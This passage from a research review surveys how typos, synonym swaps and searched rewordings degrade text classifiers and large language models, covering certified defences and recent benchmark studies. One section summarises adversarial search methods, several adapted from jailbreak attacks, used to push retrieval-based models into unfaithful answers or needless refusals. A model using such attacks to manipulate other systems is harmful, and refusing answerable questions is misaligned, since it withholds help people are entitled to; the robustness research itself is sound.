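| With every possible edit tried | 62.07% | too slow to compute |
| Certified | 38.80% | 13.93% |

With one edit allowed, Charmer was almost as effective as trying every possible edit. The certificates miss over a third of the articles that are in fact safe, but they take about 0.01 seconds per article instead of 29.

These networks read single characters and have only one convolutional layer. On film review sentences, one such network was 87.2% accurate without the limit on $G$ but had no certificates. With the limit, it was 66.6% accurate, not far above the 55.7% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. The method does not yet cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. Transformers' outputs have no fixed limit on how fast they can change, and their tokenisers add a step the calculation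 cannot handle.

Randomised smoothing can handle insertions and deletions if it deletes parts of the text instead of replacing them. *CERT-ED* (2024) classifies many copies of a text, each with random tokens deleted, and takes a vote. Two texts that differ by a few edits often become identical after deletion, so their votes must be similar. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the share of deleted tokens to the length of the text, because longer texts can lose more and still be classifiable.

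Both methods count edits in tokens, which may not match the number of typing errors. BERT's tokeniser splits the misspelling "natuee" into three pieces, so one wrong letter counts as one token replacement and two insertions.

AdaptDel increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. For a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, this corresponds to only about five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by up to six million.

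### What a certificate covers

The value of a certificate against synonym swaps depends on the quality of the synonym list. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues took their lists from counter-fitted embeddings, where Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms. Many of the texts covered by such a certificate therefore contain words that readers would not accept as replacements. An attacker can also still use any good synonym that is missing from the list. Jia and colleagues used shorter lists than those Chiang and Lee examined, and filtered them with a language model. This should help, but for evidence of the lists' quality they rely on the small reader test by Alzantot and colleagues.

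Adding more words to the synonym list covers more attacks but can make the classifier less accurate. If the list for "good" includes "tolerable", a certified classifier must give the same answer for both words, even in a review where swapping them reverses the verdict. It can do this only by relying less on the word, so it loses accuracy to protect against swaps that would also change a reader's label.

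A useless classifier can also have a higher certified accuracy than a real one. On the film review sentences, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 55.7% against any number of edits, while the real networks in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* reached at most 18.69% for a single edit. Certified accuracy therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy on unaltered texts and the exact set of permitted changes.

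An edit limit for misspellings also allows changes from one real word to another, such as "likes" to "lies", so a certificate can require the classifier to keep the same label when the meaning has changed. A limit of one or two edits excludes many texts that people can still read, such as the jumbled sentences in the eye-tracking experiments.

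## Tests of large language models on typos and synonym changes

Tests of large language models on altered text follow two designs. In one, a program adds random or human-like changes to each question, and researchers measure how far the model's average score falls. In the other, a program searches through altered versions of a question for one that makes the model fail, as TextFooler and Charmer do. Let $A(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of question $x$, and $D$ a random way of picking one. If $c(x')$ is 1 when the model answers version $x'$ correctly and 0 when it does not, the two designs measure

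$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[c(x')], \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{x' \in A(x)} c(x')\right]$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of the versions of every question lead to a wrong answer. A test with random versions would put the model's accuracy at 99%. An attacker who tried 200 versions of each question would find a failure for $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of the questions. That rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users would experience, since they would get a wrong answer to only one question in a hundred. A low attack success rate can also mislead, because the attacker may simply have searched poorly.

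Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared the two designs directly on six small language models. They replaced tokens in Wikipedia passages with either tokens chosen by a version of HotFlip or random tokens at the same positions. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, GPT-2's perplexity rose from about 50 to 123 for the random tokens and 217 for the HotFlip tokens. With up to 30% replaced, it rose to about 5,000 for the random tokens and 62,000 for the HotFlip tokens. The HotFlip tokens did more damage in all six models. However, perplexity does not measure how many more questions a model would get wrong.

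### Typos that imitate human typing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that imitates typing slips in 12 languages. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. It then makes one of the four usual edits, favouring the middle and end of the word. It takes replacement letters from neighbouring keys on that language's keyboard, and it swaps only letters typed with different hands, because such slips usually happen when the hands are out of time with each other. It doesn't change numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words.

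Volunteers and paid participants judged whether the typos in a sentence looked natural. English readers judged the typos natural in an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo's typos also looked significantly more natural in every other language tested except Arabic.

The tests covered 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Nine were base models, and the other nine were versions of them with further training to follow instructions. There were five tasks:

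- XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- Belebele tests reading comprehension.
- MMMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions.
- MGSM consists of school mathematics problems.
- Flores200 tests translation.

The next table gives the scores of the instruction-trained Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, French, German and Hindi. The percentages in the headings are the share of words with typos. Translation scores are on the BLEU scale, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

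| Task | MulTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 40% | MulTypo, 70% | Cruder program, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
| MMMLU | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| MGSM | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 |
| Flores200 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 24.2 |

Even the lightest setting is heavy, at about ten times the error rate of the Danish exam essays.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos lower mathematics scores most and that XNLI is comparatively robust. Across the Qwen models, 10% typos left XNLI scores nearly unchanged, while 70% lowered mathematics scores from around 40 to around 27. The XNLI result looks less reassuring after allowing for guessing, which gets about 33% right because there are three possible answers. As typos became more common, Gemma's XNLI score fell from 22 points above guessing to 10, a larger proportional loss than in mathematics,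 where guessing hardly ever works.

The cruder program did far more damage than MulTypo in mathematics, but only slightly more in the other tasks. A likely reason is MulTypo's rule about numbers, if the cruder program did not follow it, because a wrong digit changes the problem. The researchers also inserted real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. MulTypo was the mildest of the three sources in 12 of the 15 comparisons, so its results may understate the effect of real errors. (Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which makes that source harsher than typing slips alone.)

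At the 10% rate, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its score and the smallest lost 9.9%. The largest OLMo model lost 4.3% and the smallest lost 9.5%. In the Qwen family, the largest and smallest models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Instruction training raised scores, but neither it nor adding more worked examples to the prompt reduced the losses.

Losses also varied by language. With 10% typos, Gemma's score rose slightly in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian. Qwen's score fell by 17.5% in Bengali. It also fell more in English (5.6%) than in French, German or Russian, although Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages.

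MulTypo does not cover languages in which people type sounds and then convert them into characters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" turned the Japanese word for "participation" into a meaningless string. Swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered the accuracy of the 11 models tested, whereas choosing a wrong word that sounds the same had little effect.

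### Typos combined with second-language English

People who mistype may also be writing in a language they are still learning. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on prompts that combined learner-style English with typos. A rule-based program rewrote English prompts to imitate learners with eight first languages, for example by leaving out articles or changing word order. MulTypo then added typos.

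This table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The learner columns are averages over the eight first languages.

| Model | Original | 10% typos | 70% typos | Learner English | Learner English, 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 91.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 68.1% | 65.7% | 47.3% |
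| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 40.8% |

The two larger models performed well on typos alone, even when most words contained one. All four models lost about 20 points on text that imitated learner English.

That second loss probably comes more from the rewriting program than from the models. Liu and colleagues had two people check whether altered prompts kept both the meaning and the key information of the originals. Only 60% to 73% of the learner-style prompts did, depending on the learner's first language. Among prompts with typos, 88.3% did at the 10% typo rate, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. A model can't be expected to solve a problem that is missing facts it needs. The check covered 45 prompts from six test sets, which is too few to correct the GSM8K figures but enough to show that they don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

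Liu and colleagues also asked whether the two kinds of change make each other worse. They calculated

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{learner}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a loss compared with the original prompts. For GPT-5.2 on GSM8K with 70% typos, the separate losses are 19.6 and 5.8 points, and the combined loss is 26.6, so $\delta$ is −1.2. The combination was slightly worse than the sum of its parts. On average the losses on GSM8K simply added up, but on conversation tasks the result varied from model to model.

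The effect of the typos depended heavily on the test. With typos in 70% of the words, GPT-5.2's answers to general requests won almost as many comparisons with a reference answer as they did without typos, scoring 0.914 instead of 0.922. But on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, its success rate fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because a typo can change a keyword that the response has to contain, and a model that follows the misspelled instruction exactly as written then fails the check.

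### GPT-5.4 and the effect of model size

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found much larger losses. They misspelled 10% of the words in four sets of questions on reading comprehension, everyday physics, likely continuations of a text, and mathematics (GSM8K). One version replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard, and another swapped two adjacent characters. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets.

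| Model | Original | Keyboard slips | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos when it reasoned at length before answering, compared with 9.3 points with reasoning off. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" to the questions hardly affected the open models.

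In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 points on GSM8K at the same typo rate. The treatment of numbers may again explain part of the difference. MulTypo protects numbers from typos, whereas Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers account for most of the failures on GSM8K. If a swap turns "16" into "61", the problem has a new correct answer, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. The open models' results fit this explanation, since swaps hurt all four much more than keyboard slips did on GSM8K, but not consistently on the other datasets.

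Llama 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell less in the paper's smaller follow-up test, in which the researchers describe the typos as preserving the meaning. In the main test, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with keyboard slips and to 42.0% with swaps. In the follow-up, it fell from 69.4% to 64.2% with keyboard slips and to 68.2% with swaps. The typo rate was 10% in both tests.

GPT-5.4 is the newest leading model tested in any of these studies. None of the studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026, and the figures for older models do not apply to those newer ones.

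A model's size and general ability don't reliably predict how well it handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models on identifying what a user wants. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean text (71.8%), but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear link between size and robustness. On one of its reasoning tests, Phi-4 lost 9.79%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. However, a weak model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose, so such comparisons make small models look more robust than they are.

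Larger models also lose accuracy on Korean text with typos. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the individual letters that make up Korean syllable blocks. This lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, consistently more than deleting spaces did.

### Synonym changes made without a search

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions reworded by another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Llama wrote two new versions of each question. One replaced words with synonyms throughout, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The study did not search for the most damaging rewording of each question.

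| Test | Loss from synonyms | Loss from new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, open questions about medical cases | 1.25 of 50 points | 0.54 of 50 points |

(The SQuAD figures use F1, a score for how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one.)

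The synonyms significantly lowered MMLU scores for 22 of the 23 models, all except a tiny model that scored 13.3% on the original questions. On AMEGA, the loss was significant for only nine models. The models' ranking barely changed on MMLU but shifted more on the other two tests. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU even though it had generated the synonyms, so it had no obvious advantage from seeing its own wording.

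#### How the study checked its synonyms

The safeguards were mostly prompt instructions for Llama 3.3 to preserve the meaning, keep technical terms, and list every replacement it made. For SQuAD, the model also had to leave the words of the correct answer unchanged in the passage. Kostić and colleagues report no check by human readers.

Replacing words with synonyms can change what a question tests. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, but the reworded version offers "Ladder of necessities". One of the wrong answers, "Expectancy-value", also names a theory, and it became "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might still guess correctly, but the reworded question no longer tests whether the student knows the terms.

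The sentence-structure version left the answer options in this example unchanged, so the comparison between the two kinds of change is unfair. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on grammar, but the results would look the same if the synonym program had simply damaged more questions. Consistent with this explanation, synonyms lowered scores the most on MMLU, where they could alter the answers, and much less on SQuAD, where the answers were protected.

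Damaged questions could also explain the most surprising finding, that larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss). Suppose that rewording made a share $u$ of the questions unanswerable, so that every model had to guess among four options. A model with an original accuracy of $a$ would then lose

$$u\,(a - 0.25)$$

A stronger model loses more because it had more correct answers to lose. With $u = 16\%$, a value chosen here to fit the results, the formula comes close to the losses of many of the models:

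| Model | Original accuracy | Actual loss (points) | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.1% | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Two small models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 4B, lost about three points more than the formula predicts. The fit does not prove that 16% of the questions were unanswerable, since models might also get validly reworded questions wrong. But it does show that the correlation is not evidence that large models are more fragile. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

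### Searching for a rewording that makes a model fail

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) used the searched design on models that answer questions from retrieved documents, a setup many services use. The attacker can change the user's question but not the documents, and succeeds if the model's answer is no longer faithful to them. A reworded question counts as equivalent only if it and the original follow from each other. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged both the equivalence and the answers. As with the attacks on classifiers, the success rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly before the change.

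The study adapted five methods, most of them from attacks meant to make models produce harmful content. GCG and AutoDAN replace single words, taking candidates from BERT and filtering them by sentence similarity, much as the older attacks on classifiers did. PAIR and SECA have a language model repeatedly rewrite the whole question, guided by the target model's responses. SRA adds up to three tokens to the end of the question.

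The table summarises the results for five small open models on three sets of questions, which makes 15 combinations.

| Method | What it changes | Average success rate | Median perplexity of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Single words | 2.4% | 233 |
| GCG | Single words | 10.5% | 695 |
| PAIR | The whole wording | 20.7% | 73 |
| SECA | The whole wording | 34.5% | 99 |
| SRA | Adds up to three tokens | 46.8% | 61 |

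Word-by-word replacement was weak and produced unnatural questions, although similar methods had fooled BERT classifiers most of the time. Rewriting the whole question produced more fluent text and succeeded more often. SRA did best in 12 of the 15 combinations, but it does not reword the question. Its low perplexity is expected because nearly all of the text is the user's original question.

SRA's successful attacks also include changed questions that may not be equivalent to the originals. In one example, it added the letter "A" after a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. The letter adds no facts, but it can make the text look like a multiple-choice quiz. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters continued the text as though "A" were the first option, made up three more options and chose the wrong one.

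For models available only through an online service, the study used PAIR and a version of SECA that needs only the model's answers. These are SECA's success rates:

| Model | Financial filings | General facts | Deliberately false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
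| MiniMax M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

The highest rates come from passages that contradict common knowledge, which the model is supposed to follow anyway. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on them fell from 72% to 22%. An answer counted as a failure here can be factually correct. For example, one passage describes a facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as not infectious. After PAIR reworded the question, MiniMax answered that the disease was a transmissible cancer, which is true but counts as a hallucination in the test.

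Many other failures were refusals. In one example, a passage explains that chickens became healthier after farmers removed the local hawks. Gemini answered correctly when asked what would most likely happen next, but said that it could not answer when asked about "the most probable subsequent event". Refusing or hedging occurred in about 23% of the online models' failures and in 33% to 56% of the open models' failures, where several of the attacks were designed to produce the words "Unable to answer". Unsupported or invented content occurred in 11% to 20% of failures for the online models and 6% to 9% for the open models. Most of these failures to use the passage are not what people usually mean by hallucination.

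The success rates also depend on how accurately the judge assesses equivalence. Two people checked 150 examples, and their agreement with the judge was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for randomly chosen texts, but a search tries many rewordings and can succeed by finding one that the judge wrongly accepts. In one published example, GCG changed "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share", and Llama 3.1 replied that it could not answer, which was reasonable because the new question makes no sense.

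Sharma and colleagues did not test ordinary rewordings, chosen without a search, on the same questions, so their results cannot show how much of the damage came from the search and how much any rewording would have caused. They also note that they tested only smaller models without extended reasoning, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

### How altered words affect a model internally

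Attacks on BERT had already shown that misspellings break words into unusual tokens. Zhu and colleagues studied how four open models process these tokens through *attention*, a mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. When 30% of the words had typos, the broken tokens received between 14% and 53% of the attention, depending on the model and the kind of typo. This was often more than their share of the text.

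When the researchers weakened the model's attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell further, by up to 31 points. The model apparently needs the fragments to work out the intended word, rather than being distracted by them.

In a further experiment, they ran the models on misspelled GSM8K problems but inserted the attention pattern, the token embeddings, or both from the models' internal calculations on the correctly spelled versions. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy recovered, and a negative figure means accuracy fell further.

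| Restored | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring correct attention alone made performance worse, since it directed the model to the right places in the text while the wrong tokens were still there. Restoring the tokens as well nearly gives the model the original problem, so the recovery in three of the models is unsurprising. Each figure is based on 100 problems and is very uncertain, especially for Qwen3.5, which had lost only 14 points to begin with.

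Zhu and colleagues also argue that misspellings cause errors by breaking tokens, not by making the text longer. Their direct test of this is weak. They padded 500 problems with neutral words to match the length of the misspelled versions. Llama 3.1 solved ten fewer problems with keyboard slips (64.2%) than with padding (66.2%), but it solved more with swapped letters (68.2%). Better support comes from a larger analysis of 4,160 examples, in which broken tokens predicted which answers would change from right to wrong, even after accounting for the number of added tokens.

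Chan and colleagues compared how six kinds of change to a text, including typos and WordNet synonyms, affect GPT-2's internal state. Typos left that state less similar to the original than most other changes did. Part of the difference is an artefact, because the extra tokens from a misspelled word shift all the later ones and the comparison then matches tokens that do not correspond. The rates are also not equivalent, because the typo rate applies to characters and the synonym rate to words. At a typo rate of 5%, about 23% of five-letter words would contain at least one typo.

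Chan and colleagues also looked for the most important of GPT-2's 144 *attention heads*, each of which calculates its own attention pattern. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for the unaltered text and measured how much of the damage this undid. Replacing the output of heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to undid the most damage. They caution that this correlation does not establish that copying is the cause. The method also requires the original and altered texts to have the same number of tokens, so they could apply it only to replaced or shuffled tokens, not to typos or synonyms.

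A different experiment suggests that letter order matters less than models' trouble with misspellings implies. Sperduti and Moreo had found that few English words become ambiguous when their inner letters change order. They also tried ignoring the order of all letters, including the first and last. Only 1.27% of the distinct words then shared their letters with another word, and BERT picked the right one from the context 97% of the time. They then trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text with the letters of each word sorted alphabetically. These models lost less performance than the researchers had expected.

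However, sorting gives every word one fixed new spelling. With its first and last letters kept in place, "embedding" always becomes "ebddeimng", and a model can learn that string like any other word. Typos can turn the same word into hundreds of different strings, most of which the model has rarely or never seen. The experiment therefore shows that scrambled words keep most of the information a model needs, but it doesn't show that a model trained on normal spelling can recover that information.
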